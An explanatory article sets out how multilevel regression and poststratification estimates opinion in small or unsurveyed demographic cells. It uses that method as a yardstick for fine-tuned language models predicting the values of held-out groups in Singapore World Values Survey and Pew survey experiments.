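# Multilevel regression and poststratification as a yardstick for language models that predict the values of unseen demographic groups

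## Surveys, demographic cells and models trained on survey answers

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a statistical method for estimating what small groups think, using a survey too small to measure each group on its own. Political scientists use it to estimate opinion in states and municipalities from national polls, and *Bounding MrP* (2026) calls it the standard approach for doing so. A statistician first fits a model that predicts each demographic group's opinion from the group's characteristics, then averages the predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

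Researchers have recently tried to make the same estimates by asking a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer survey questions as a member of the group would. Some first train the model on real survey answers and report that it then does better, even on groups whose answers were not used in training. Statisticians have long used MRP to make estimates for groups with few or no respondents, so it offers a yardstick for these reported improvements.

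### How a survey runs out of people

The World Values Survey is an international research programme that has studied people's values since 1981. The Institute of Policy Studies ran the Singapore part of its seventh wave, for which interviewers visited randomly generated addresses between November 2019 and March 2020. They recruited citizens and permanent residents aged 21 and over, and 2,012 people completed the survey, according to the institute's project page, *World Values Survey (Singapore Component)*.

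That sample is large enough to describe Singapore as a whole. If half the country holds some view, a random sample of this size will give a figure within about two percentage points of the true one 95% of the time. The same calculation gives a margin of about six points for the 275 Muslims in the sample, and about sixteen for the 36 respondents who were both Indian and Muslim. A view that half of all Indian Muslims hold could therefore easily show up in the survey as 36% or 64%.

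Each added characteristic makes the groups smaller. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this survey to test language models in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* They sorted respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, which left two sexes, six age groups, three ethnicities and seven religions large enough to use. Crossing all four characteristics would make 252 groups averaging eight people each. They crossed only two at a time and ignored any group with fewer than 30 respondents. Even so, 15 of the 42 combinations of age and religion were too small, as was the group of Chinese Muslims, which had eight respondents.

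Even a large survey yields small groups once it is divided by a few characteristics. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, split a Korean media survey of more than 8,000 respondents by only sex and seven age bands. The smallest of the fourteen groups had fewer than 250 people.

A *cell* is a group of people who share a combination of characteristics, such as Muslims aged 55 to 64, of whom the Singapore sample has 51. A *margin* is a group that shares one characteristic, such as all Muslims. A *stratum* is the full set of cells for one choice of characteristics, such as all combinations of age group and religion. Tan and colleagues use "subgroup" for both cells and margins. Cell labels can be misleading. For example, the youngest age group in the Singapore study is labelled "16–24", although the interviewers recruited nobody under 21.

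### Three ways to estimate a cell

The obvious way to estimate what Indian Muslims in Singapore think about homosexuality is to use only the answers from the 36 respondents in that group. Statisticians call this *no pooling*, or direct estimation. It doesn't pull the estimate towards other groups' opinions, but an estimate from 36 people is noisy, and a cell with no respondents gets no estimate.

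*Complete pooling*, at the other extreme, gives every cell the whole-sample estimate. This estimate is stable because it is based on 2,012 people, but it is wrong wherever groups really differ. Religious groups do differ on this subject. The Straits Times (2021) reported from the same survey that 75.2% of Muslims considered homosexuality never or seldom justifiable, the highest share of any religious group.

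*Partial pooling* lies between the two. The statistician calculates a figure from similar cells, here other Indians and other Muslims, and pulls the estimate from the 36 answers toward it. The fewer respondents a cell has, the stronger the pull. Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, describe the three approaches as points on a continuum, and the model estimates its position on that continuum from the data. The more the groups in the survey differ, the less the model pools. A tutorial from Stan, a programming language for statistical models, explains that no pooling amounts to assuming infinite variation between groups, and complete pooling to assuming none.

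Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, estimated the level of radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, in each of Minnesota's 85 counties from measurements in 919 houses. Complete pooling gave every county the same estimate, so it could not show which counties had dangerous levels. No pooling gave Lac qui Parle County an implausibly high average from only two houses. The multilevel model pooled partially, which moved that county's estimate back toward the others.

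Gelman then removed counties one at a time and predicted each missing county's average from the rest. The no-pooling model could not make a prediction. The typical error, on the study's logarithmic scale, was 0.50 for complete pooling and 0.40 for the multilevel model. The multilevel model improved on complete pooling without any radon readings from the missing county, by using the amount of uranium in that county's soil and the relation between uranium and radon in the other counties.

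The same test can be run on people. A *held-out cell* is a cell whose answers researchers keep from the model and use only to score it. Its characteristics take the place of the soil uranium. For example, researchers can know how Indians and how Muslims answered without having interviewed an Indian Muslim. Kim points out that the averaging step of MRP has no effect on a single cell, so the multilevel model supplies the whole estimate.

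Characteristics can predict a cell's opinion only up to a point. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) notes that when survey statisticians have no respondents in a cell, they usually rely on the margins, which ignores interactions. An *interaction* is the part of a cell's opinion left over after adding up the separate effects of its characteristics. If Indian Muslims were far more relaxed about some question than the figures for Indians and for Muslims imply, neither margin would show it. A multilevel model with no respondents from the cell would miss it too, unless something else in the data indicated it.

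### Training a language model on survey answers

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anything in that writing about Singapore, Buddhism or old age can affect the weights.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of such a model on a chosen set of examples. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computation, so many researchers, including Tan and colleagues, use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze the original weights and train only a pair of small matrices added alongside each large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the pair holds about 65,000 at the setting Tan and colleagues chose. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the technique, reported that it cut the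 number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000 and matched or beat full fine-tuning in quality on several models. One matrix of each pair usually starts at zero, so that training begins from exactly the original model's behaviour (*BaLoRA*, 2026).

The original weights stay in place, so a fine-tuned model's answer about a group can draw on both the general text it was first trained on and the survey examples it was fine-tuned on. A multilevel model can draw only on the survey and any facts about the groups that the statistician adds.

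To get answers for a particular group, researchers use a *persona prompt*, an instruction telling the model to answer as a typical member of that group. Tan and colleagues told their models to "respond from the perspective of a typical Singaporean" with the characteristics in question. One of their training examples, slightly shortened, has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Persona | A typical Singaporean who is female and Buddhist |
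| Question | Should the government have the right to collect information on anyone in the country without their knowledge? |
| Options | 1 = definitely should; 2 = probably should; 3 = probably should not; 4 = definitely should not |
| Target | Answer: 4 |

The model receives the persona, the question and the options, and training adjusts the small matrices to make the target a more likely continuation. Tan and colleagues made 10,700 such examples by combining 50 groups with 214 questions. To test a trained model, they gave it personas from cells outside those 50 and compared its answers with those of the real respondents.

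### What counts as a right answer

The 4 in the table is the *modal answer* of 292 Buddhist women, the option that more of them chose than any other. The women did not all agree, and reporting only the modal answer discards nearly all of the *full answer distribution*, which is the share of a group that chose each option.

How much this loses depends on the question. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a data catalogue entry, lists the Singapore counts for every answer. On the question about collecting information, 880 people in the whole sample chose option 4, 647 chose option 3, 301 chose option 2 and 136 chose option 1. The modal answer is 4, but more than half of those who answered chose something else, and most of them chose option 3, which is on the same side of the scale.

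The death penalty is a harder case. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), 453 people chose 5 and 448 chose 1. The modal answer is 5, but it would have been 1 if three people had switched from 5 to 1. Someone who saw only the modal answer would picture a country near the middle of the scale and would not know that almost as many people reject the death penalty outright. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that modal answers may silence minority viewpoints within a group.

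They scored their models against these modal answers in two ways. *Accuracy* is the percentage of group-question pairs for which the model gives the group's modal answer. *Normalised mean absolute error* (NMAE) is the average distance between the model's answer and the modal answer, as a share of the scale's length.

The modal answer of the Buddhist women in the earlier example is 4 on a scale from 1 to 4. If one model predicts 3 and another predicts 1, the two mistakes count equally under accuracy. Under NMAE, the first model has an error of 0.33 because it is off by one step out of three, and the second has an error of 1 because it is off by the full length of the scale. When Tan and colleagues put this question to GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in free conversation, both models took on the persona and chose option 2. That answer would have counted as an error of 0.67 on the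 numerical task.

Under NMAE, a miss by one step gives an error of 0.33 on a four-point question but 0.11 on a ten-point one. NMAE also measures distance from the modal answer, which a few respondents can change. A model that answered 1 on the death penalty for Singapore as a whole would score an error of 0.44, even though 448 people gave that answer and 453 gave the modal one. Neither measure can show whether a model predicts the split of answers within a group correctly.

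### The question for unseen groups

Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised accuracy on held-out cells by an average of 17.4 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the models learn to build a persona from its demographic parts, and suggest that developers may not need survey data for every combination of identities. A multilevel model is designed to build its estimate for a cell from such parts, and running it takes very little computation.

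When a fine-tuned model improves on a group left out of its training data, how much of that improvement would a multilevel model have achieved with the same survey answers? Kim found that the literature on "synthetic respondents", language models that stand in for people in surveys, had not compared them with the estimators survey methodologists would otherwise use, and then made that comparison for media use in Korea.

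The answer matters to anyone who uses a language model to estimate the values of a small group. Kim's examples of people who need figures for narrow groups are a regulator interested in men in their twenties and a product team interested in women over seventy. Both would save money if a language model could replace the interviews. But if the language model's gain is no larger than a multilevel model's, its estimate for Indian Muslims may be little more than a combination of the values of Indians in general and Muslims in general. It could miss anything peculiar to Indian Muslims, and the regulator could have got an equally good estimate, with a range of uncertainty, from a regression. If the gain is clearly larger, the language model is probably adding information that the survey margins lack, and the case for using it is much stronger.

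To settle this, the regulator has to test both kinds of model on the same held-out cells, where real answers exist. Reading the model's answers is not enough, because they will sound equally fluent either way, and nobody can check the answers for a group that has never been interviewed.

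## How to predict a group nobody surveyed

Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of older Muslims agree with a statement, but the survey included no older Muslims. It did include younger Muslims and older people of other religions. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) uses their answers to estimate the share in four steps. A statistician first chooses the characteristics that define the cells, such as age and religion, and fits a multilevel model to the answers. The statistician then uses the model to make a prediction for every cell, including those with no respondents, and averages the predictions, weighting each cell by its population.

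### Choosing the characteristics

A cell can be as narrow as middle-aged white women with postgraduate education in California, an example from *Introduction to MRP*, an online guide with case studies. The survey has to record each characteristic, and for the averaging step the statistician also has to know how many people in the population belong to each cell. *Bounding MrP* explains that the method needs the full table of combinations, so separate totals for women, graduates and Californians are not enough.

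Such a table does not always exist. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) describes a New York City survey whose population figures came from a government sample of about 2,000 residents a year. The sample was large enough to estimate the number of white women in the city, but not the number of married white women aged 30 to 45 without a high school diploma. Statisticians can estimate the missing counts with a procedure that keeps the interactions in the table as small as the known totals allow.

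Gelman also advises including any variable that affects who ends up in the sample and might predict their answers, because MRP treats the respondents in a cell as a random sample of that cell. If interviewers reached only the healthiest older Muslims, and health affects the answer, a model without health in it will be wrong about older Muslims in general. For American telephone polls, the starting list of variables was the number of adults and phone lines in the household, the region, and the respondent's sex, ethnicity, age and education.

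Each extra characteristic multiplies the number of cells but only adds to the number of effects the model has to estimate. *Poststratification*, a chapter of the user guide for the programming language Stan, gives an example with four age brackets, two sexes, five income brackets and fifty states, which make 2,000 cells but only 4 + 2 + 5 + 50 = 61 effects. In the Singapore survey, the 252 cells need only 18 effects, which a sample of 2,012 people is large enough to estimate.

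### Writing a cell's opinion as a sum

For cells defined by age and religion, the model is:

logit(p) = intercept + age effect + religion effect + cell deviation

Here p is the share of the cell that agrees with the statement. Its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). A share of 50% has a logit of 0, 21% has a logit of about −1.3, and 79% about +1.3. Statisticians add effects on this scale because adding percentages can give impossible results. If half the population agrees and two characteristics each lower the figure by 30 points, subtraction puts people with both at −10%. Every logit converts back to a share between 0 and 100%.

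The intercept sets the general level of agreement. The age effect shifts all cells of one age by the same amount, whatever their religion, and the religion effect does the same for all cells of one religion, whatever their age. The cell deviation is the interaction, which applies to only one combination of age and religion.

| Term | Number of values in the Singapore survey | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
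| Intercept | 1 | None, or a very broad one |
| Age effect | 6 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation σ₁ |
| Religion effect | 7 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation σ₂ |
| Cell deviation | 42 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation τ |

The normal distributions make the model multilevel. They all have a mean of zero because the intercept accounts for the general level. The model estimates each standard deviation from the survey along with the effects.

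Some versions of MRP leave out cell deviations. Stan's example only adds up the effects of single characteristics. Gelman's model of polls from the 1988 American presidential election has effects for four age groups and four education levels, plus a separate batch of sixteen effects for their combinations. The two versions usually give similar central estimates for an empty cell. But a model without deviations treats the sum of the effects as exact for every cell, so its uncertainty range will be too narrow wherever interactions exist.

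If the Muslims in a sample are younger than everyone else, part of the raw gap between Muslims and others is due to age. The model accounts for this by estimating all the effects together, which amounts to comparing Muslims with non-Muslims of the same age. To predict the values of Muslims at an age where it has no Muslim respondents, it can then combine the religion effect with the effect of that age.

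The model estimates τ from how far the cells that have respondents scatter around the sum of their effects. Small samples are noisy, so some scatter would appear even if every true deviation were zero. Suppose 40% of people agree in cells of 35 respondents. Sampling noise alone would then scatter the cells' logits with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the actual scatter is 0.46, the variance beyond sampling noise is 0.46² − 0.35², or about 0.09, and τ is the square root of that, 0.3. If the actual scatter is no more than 0.35, there is no evidence of interactions and the estimate of τ will be close to zero.

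Estimating how much categories vary requires a reasonable number of them. Stan's guide uses a single ordinary coefficient for sex because two categories are too few. Gelman found that even four age groups and four education levels left little information for partial pooling, so the multilevel and ordinary regressions treated those effects similarly. Singapore's six age groups and seven religions are not many more. Pooling suits the cell deviations better, since 27 of the 42 combinations of age and religion have at least 30 respondents.

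### Weighing a cell's respondents against its margins

When a cell has respondents, the model combines two estimates of its opinion. The first, y, is the logit of the share of its respondents who agree. The second, m, is the sum of the intercept, the age effect and the religion effect.

The estimate y comes from a small sample, so it misses the cell's true value by sampling error, which has variance s²/n, where n is the number of respondents and s² is the variance for a single respondent. The estimate m comes from the margins, which leave out whatever is peculiar to the cell, so it misses the true value by the cell deviation, which has variance τ².

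A combined estimate puts a weight w on the respondents and the rest on the margins: w × y + (1 − w) × m. If the two errors are independent, the variance of its error is

w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives w × s²/n = (1 − w) × τ², and so

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n) = n / (n + s²/τ²)

Statisticians call this the shrinkage weight because it determines how far the estimate shrinks from the respondents' figure toward the prediction. Gelman derives an equivalent formula for a simpler model, in which every cell's estimate shrinks toward one overall average. In the age and religion model, each cell's estimate shrinks toward its own prediction, m.

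The ratio s²/τ² is the number of respondents at which the weight is one half. If cells deviate widely from the sum of their effects, τ is large, the ratio is small and even a few respondents outweigh the margins. As τ grows without limit, the weight approaches 1, which is no pooling. When τ is zero, the weight is zero and the estimate depends only on the margins. If the age and religion effects are also zero, every cell gets the same estimate, which is complete pooling.

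### What an empty cell gets

When a cell has no respondents, n is 0, so w is 0 and the estimate is m. The model gives the same result directly, because without answers from the cell, the estimate of its deviation stays at zero, the mean of the normal distribution it comes from. The cell therefore gets the intercept plus the effects of its margins. *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019), an overview of the field, lists estimates for empty cells as one of two benefits of partial pooling for poststratification, along with less noise in cells with few respondents.

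An example with invented numbers shows the size of these quantities. Let the intercept be 0, so that a cell with average effects is at 50%. Let the effect of old age be −0.5, the effect of being Muslim −0.8, and τ 0.3. The prediction for older Muslims is

0 − 0.5 − 0.8 + 0 = −1.3

which converts to 21%.

The true deviation is unlikely to be exactly zero. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, 95% of values lie within 0.59 of the mean, so the cell's true logit should lie between about −1.89 and −0.71, which corresponds to a range of 13% to 33%.

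This range includes only the uncertainty about the deviation, but the intercept and the effects are estimates too. In the Singapore survey, for example, holding out Muslims aged 55 to 64 would leave 224 of the 275 Muslims to estimate the religion effect from. Error in the effects often matters less than the deviation, however. If the sum of the effects had a standard error of 0.15, the range would widen only to between 12% and 34%.

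Now suppose that interviewers go back and find 35 older Muslims, of whom 14, or 40%, agree. The logit of 40% is −0.41. On the logit scale, s² is 1 / (p × (1 − p)), which is 1 / (0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.2. Dividing by τ², which is 0.09, gives about 46. The weight on the respondents is then

35 / (35 + 46) = 0.43

and the combined logit is 0.43 × (−0.41) + 0.57 × (−1.3), or about −0.91. That converts to 29%. The calculation treats the sampling error as normal, which is only approximately right for 35 yes-or-no answers. Without that approximation the most probable value is 28%.

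With the same 40% agreeing in samples of other sizes, the estimate moves from the margins' prediction toward the respondents' own figure:

| Respondents in the cell | Weight on the respondents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 24% |
| 35 | 0.43 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 33% |
| 500 | 0.92 | 38% |

In this example, knowing the margins provides about as much information as 46 interviews. The prediction for the empty cell ranges from 13% to 33%, which is more precise than an estimate from the 35 respondents alone (about 24% to 56%). Combining the two gives a range of about 20% to 38%.

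These results depend on τ. If cells typically deviated by 0.6 instead of 0.3, the margins would provide only as much information as about 12 interviews, and the range for the empty cell would run from 8% to 47%. The model also estimates τ from cells with respondents and applies it to a cell without any. This requires exchangeability, the assumption that nothing known in advance distinguishes one cell's deviation from another's.

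An empty cell is much easier to predict than an empty margin. If the survey had interviewed no Muslims of any age, the model would also have no information about the effect of being Muslim, so it would set that to zero too. The estimate for older Muslims would then be −0.5 on the logit scale, or 38%, which is the figure for older people with an average religion effect. If religion effects had a standard deviation of 0.6, the range would run from 14% to 69%, too wide to be much use.

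The election poll that Gelman analysed had no respondents from some American states. An ordinary regression could not include an effect for every state, but the multilevel model could, because it filled in the missing effects from a distribution. Statisticians can do better than assuming an effect of zero for a missing group by adding facts about that group. Stan's guide suggests using a state's average income or its vote in a previous election, just as the radon study used soil uranium. The accuracy of the prediction then depends on how closely those facts correlate with opinion.

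### From a percentage to a modal answer

The model so far predicts the share of a group that agrees, whereas Tan and colleagues asked their language models for the most common answer on scales with several options. An *ordered* logistic model handles these scales. It uses the same sum of effects to shift a group along a continuous scale from one end of the question to the other. Fixed cut-points divide the scale into the answer options, and the share of people between two cut-points is the predicted share choosing that option.

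For example, on the question about governments collecting information on people without their knowledge, 7% of the whole Singapore sample chose option 1, 15% option 2, 33% option 3 and 45% option 4. These shares put the three cut-points at −2.6, −1.25 and 0.21. If a cell's effects add up to −0.5, which shifts answers toward option 1, the predicted shares become 11%, 21%, 35% and 33%, and the most common answer changes from option 4 to option 3.

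A multilevel model can therefore produce the same kind of answer as the language model, so researchers can score both by accuracy and NMAE. The multilevel model also estimates the share of the group choosing each option, which shows when the top two are nearly tied, as they are here.

### Averaging the cells

The last step of MRP turns cell estimates into an estimate for a larger population. The statistician multiplies each cell's estimate by the number of people in the cell, adds up the results and divides by the total population:

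population estimate = sum of (cell population × cell estimate) / sum of cell populations

Stan's guide gives the example of a university with 20,000 undergraduates, 5,000 graduate students and 2,000 continuing education students. Support for a proposal is 25%, 40% and 80% in the three groups. That makes 5,000 + 2,000 + 1,600 = 8,600 supporters among 27,000 students, or 32%.

This step can correct for a very unrepresentative sample. Before the 2012 American presidential election, Wang and colleagues polled users of the Xbox games console. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of the electorate. After MRP, their estimates agreed with those from large representative polls. *Introduction to MRP* cites their work as evidence that unrepresentative surveys can yield accurate estimates when properly adjusted.

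As Kim noted, averaging has no effect when the target is a single cell. If the university wants an estimate only for its continuing education students, the sum has one term, 2,000 × 80% / 2,000 = 80%, and the population count cancels regardless of its value.

Poststratification would matter if the model's cells were finer than the target group. If the model included sex and ethnicity as well as age and religion, it would give several estimates for older Muslims, one for each combination of sex and ethnicity, and a statistician would need population counts to average them. With cells defined by age and religion alone, there is only one estimate for older Muslims, so no counts are needed.

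So a comparison with language models on single cells involves only the regression half of MRP. Both kinds of model supply a prediction for each cell. According to Stan's guide, the averaging step could use any kind of prediction, including one from a neural network. Language models are neural networks, so a researcher who wanted a national figure could weight either model's predictions with the same population table. Predictions for single cells don't benefit from this weighting, which is the correction MRP is best known for.

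### From small towns to state polls

The population half of MRP is older. In 1940, Deming and Stephan published a procedure for adjusting samples to known population totals. The regression half grew out of later work on small areas. In the 1970s the US Census Bureau needed income figures, used to distribute federal money, for places with fewer than 1,000 people, but its samples there were tiny. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot (1979) adjusted each place's sample figure toward a regression prediction, by an amount that depended on how noisy the figure was. Their estimates had smaller average errors than either the sample figures or the averages of the surrounding counties, and the bureau adopted them. Kim credits their model with making this kind of adjustment usable for official statistics.

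Gelman and Little (1997), in *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, combined a multilevel model with population counts. Survey researchers already weighted cells by population, but they could use only as many cells as their samples could fill. The multilevel model allowed many more. Gelman and Little applied it to American pre-election polls, with cells defined by state and the usual demographic characteristics, and compared the state estimates with the election results.

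In *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004) tested the approach on polls from the 1988 and 1992 presidential elections and found that it outperformed the models political scientists more commonly used. Election results let them check their estimates, but they expected the method to be most useful for issues on which states never vote. They used census totals for 64 demographic categories in each of the 50 states, or 3,200 cells, which is more than the number of respondents in many national polls.

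Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2009) then compared MRP with the usual alternative, which estimates each state's opinion directly from its own respondents in national polls. They found that MRP could give reasonably accurate state estimates from a single national poll of about 1,400 people. A poll of that size has an average of 28 respondents per state, and far fewer in the smallest states. A direct estimate from 28 people has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

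These tests are good evidence that MRP works for states, but weaker evidence that it works for single cells. A state estimate averages many cells, and their deviations partly cancel. In the example of the older Muslims, a typical deviation is about five percentage points. If a state had 64 cells of equal size with independent deviations of that size, they would move its average by only about 0.6 points. A model could therefore miss every interaction between demographic characteristics and still estimate the state well. The election models also included effects for states and for demographic groups, but not for combinations of the two. Gelman wrote in 2007 that it was unclear how the method would perform with those combinations included.

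## Establishing what was unseen in the fine-tuning experiments

Tan and colleagues tested language models on single cells, which are harder to predict than the whole states on which the election studies tested MRP. They scored the models only on cells kept out of the training data. But the rest of the training data can still contain most of the information about a missing cell, and in the Singapore study it contained a great deal. An American experiment and an international one left much more out of the training data.

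### The Singapore experiment

Tan and colleagues split 98 groups into 50 for training and 48 for testing. The training groups were all 18 margins and the 32 cells that combine sex with age, ethnicity or religion. The test cells were 27 combinations of age and religion, 13 of age and ethnicity, and 8 of ethnicity and religion. During training, for example, a model received the answers of Muslims, Muslim women and people aged 55 to 64, but not those of Muslims aged 55 to 64.

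Training and testing used the same 214 questions. The test set has 10,177 group-question pairs, slightly fewer than 48 × 214, because some of the smaller cells had fewer than 30 valid answers to some questions.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, each with at most about eight billion weights. Three of the models (SEA-LION, Sailor2 and SeaLLMs) specialise in Southeast Asian languages. The team trained each model on every example once, at a learning rate of 0.000001. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the weights, and they kept it low so that the models would not overfit a small dataset or lose existing abilities.

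Accuracy on the test cells rose in all seven models:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2-8B | 35.6% | 72.0% | 36.4 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 44.0% | 69.6% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2% | 66.1% | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 68.5% | 17.1 |
| SEA-LION-v3-8B | 53.0% | 64.2% | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 50.8% | 6.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 42.7% | 45.6% | 2.9 |
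| Average | 45.0% | 62.4% | 17.4 |

The average NMAE fell by 0.096, from about 0.27 to 0.17. After fine-tuning, five of the seven small models scored higher than GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025 that scored 57.4% without fine-tuning. The models improved by very different amounts. Sailor2 went from the lowest score to the highest, while Phi-4-mini hardly improved.

Part of the improvement may come from fewer refusals rather than from anything the models learned about groups. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B refused to answer 4.9% of the test items. For example, it would not give a number for how justifiable homosexuality is, whichever group the prompt named. After fine-tuning, it refused none. If refusals counted as wrong answers, ending them could explain some of that model's 6.6-point gain. The other models refused less often or not at all.

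The gain was also much smaller when the models answered in free conversation. Tan and colleagues had another language model compare each answer with GPT-4.1's and judge which was closer to the group's real most common answer. Fine-tuning raised the small models' win rate by an average of 2.2 points.

### The authors' reading

Tan and colleagues call their design a test of "compositional generalisation", the ability to handle a new combination of familiar parts. They conclude from the results on the test cells that the models are "learning to synthesise a persona from its constituent demographic parts" rather than just memorising the answers that go with particular labels.

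The results are evidence against memorisation. On the 50 training groups, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 63.9%, a gain of 18.7 points. The gain on the test cells was 17.4 points, or 93% as large. A model that had memorised labels would have done far better on the groups it trained on, but these models still got more than a third of their training answers wrong.

But the similar gains don't show that the models combine parts. The same gains would appear if fine-tuning mainly taught the models how Singaporeans in general answer each question, since that knowledge helps equally with groups inside and outside the training data.

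### What the models had already seen

The models had trained on every test question 50 times, each time with a different group's modal answer. They had also trained on every margin, so for any question about Muslims aged 55 to 64, the training data included the answers of six groups that share either their religion or their age range: all Muslims, Muslim men, Muslim women, everyone aged 55 to 64, men of that age, and women of that age.

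The training and test labels also came from the same respondents. For example, each answer from a Chinese Buddhist woman aged 50 helped determine the training labels for seven groups (women, people aged 45 to 54, Chinese, Buddhists, women aged 45 to 54, Chinese women and Buddhist women). It also helped determine the test labels for three cells (Buddhists aged 45 to 54, Chinese aged 45 to 54, and Chinese Buddhists). Since every respondent has a sex and an age, everyone who contributed to a test label also contributed to the training labels.

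Sharing respondents makes the test easier, because the training and test labels share sampling errors. Suppose the interviewers happened to reach unusually strict Buddhists. The training label for Buddhists might then be wrong about Buddhists in general, and the test label for Chinese Buddhists would probably be wrong in the same direction. A model that repeated the error would score higher for it. Tan and colleagues give confidence intervals of about one point either way for the gains, but they calculated them by resampling group-question pairs with the labels fixed, so the intervals don't cover errors in the labels.

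A stricter test would remove a cell's respondents before calculating the training labels. This would work for Muslims aged 55 to 64, since 224 other Muslims would remain, but not for Indian Hindus, since the sample has only two other Hindus.

### How far the test cells overlap with the margins

Ethnicity and religion go together so closely in Singapore that some of the test cells are nearly the same group of people as a training margin. The respondent counts that Tan and colleagues published make it possible to calculate the overlap for all eight combinations of ethnicity and religion:

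| Test cell | Respondents | Closest training margin | Cell's share of that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Buddhists | 517 | 525 Buddhists | 98% |
| Indian Hindus | 109 | 111 Hindus | 98% |
| Chinese of another religion | 149 | 154 people of another religion | 97% |
| Malay Muslims | 227 | 236 Malays | 96% |
| Chinese without a religion | 451 | 472 people without a religion | 96% |
| Chinese Protestants | 328 | 347 Protestants | 95% |
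| Chinese Catholics | 95 | 126 Catholics | 75% |
| Indian Muslims | 36 | 190 Indians | 19% |

Six of the eight cells each make up at least 94% of a margin from the training data, so the modal answers of the cell and the margin can hardly differ. For example, only nine of the Malays are not Muslim, so excluding them changes one option's lead over another by at most nine people. If the most popular answer among Malays leads by more than nine people, or about four percentage points, it is also the most popular answer among Malay Muslims. For Hindus, a lead of three people is enough.

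A model can therefore do well on these six cells by repeating the margin's answer, without combining anything. Consistent with this, average accuracy after fine-tuning was 66.9% for Indian Hindus and 66.3% for all Hindus, and accuracy on each of the six cells was within two points of accuracy on its margin.

The other test cells overlap less with any one margin. Because most Singaporeans are Chinese, each of the six cells of Chinese respondents of a given age makes up 71% to 85% of its age group. Each of the seven Malay and Indian cells makes up only 16% to 27% of its closest margin. For the 27 combinations of age and religion, the share ranges from 13%, for Muslims aged 65 and over, to 33%, for Hindus aged 35 to 44.

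This overlap explains little of the average gain. The six near-copies make up only 13% of the test items, and without them the gain would still be about 17 points. The models also improved no more on the near-copies than on the other two combinations of ethnicity and religion, with an average gain of 18.9 points on each set. The gain was 18.6 points for Indian Muslims, who are a small share of both Indians and Muslims, and 18.5 points for Malay Muslims. It was slightly lower, at 16.4 points, on the combinations of age and religion.

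The overlap does affect which cells can serve as evidence for the paper's interpretation. Results for Indian Hindus can't show whether a model can combine "Indian" with "Hindu". The combinations of age and religion are a much better test, and they supply more than half of the test items. Even for these combinations, the model had been trained on every question, both margins and the same respondents' answers in another form.

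The models could also have seen the test answers in the general text they first trained on, which may include results of the World Values Survey. Newspapers had reported some of the Singapore figures by religion. Tan and colleagues cannot fully exclude this, but they think it is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gains, because the gains appeared in several families of models, GPT-4.1 scored only 57.4%, and predicting each group's modal answer is much harder than recalling national figures. These reasons make it unlikely that the models recalled the survey wholesale, though fine-tuning could still have helped a model use fragments of it.

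### New questions and new groups in American polls

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions absent from the models' training set. The training part of their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a series of surveys by the Pew Research Center. For each question, it gives the answers of 22 groups, each defined by a single trait, such as Southerners, Republicans, Hindus and people earning less than $30,000.

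They used this data to fine-tune four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, training them to predict the full distribution of answers instead of the most common answer. They scored each prediction by its Wasserstein distance from the real distribution, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Lower scores are better.

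The main test used about 500 questions from other surveys in the same series, some on topics absent from the training data, such as guns. With the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning reduced the average distance from 0.173 to 0.106. Because the survey figures contain sampling noise, even a perfect prediction would have an average distance above zero. Suh and colleagues estimated this minimum at 0.031 by repeatedly resampling the real respondents.

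They then calculated the share of the gap between the original model and the floor that fine-tuning had closed. For people aged 65 and over, for example, the distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115, and the floor was 0.013. Fine-tuning therefore closed 0.080 of the 0.182 gap, or 44%.

| Groups | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 22 groups in the training data | 46.7% |
| 23 groups not in the training data | 43.1% |
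| Four age groups, which are among those 23 | 44.7% |

The questions were new for all these groups, so the difference between the rows comes from the groups and not from the questions. Leaving a group out of training cost very little. The result for age is the most striking, because the training data did not divide respondents by age at all. Whatever the fine-tuned model used to tell the old from the young came from its earlier training on general text, if it did tell them apart. (In a separate test, Suh and colleagues found that its predictions do respond to the group named in the prompt.)

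The model did worst on groups with uninformative labels or few respondents. It closed 28% of the gap for people whose race the survey recorded as "other", and 30% for Orthodox Christians. It did best on people who called themselves very conservative, at 56%. The training data included conservatives, moderates and liberals, so this group was just past the conservative end of the range the model was trained on.

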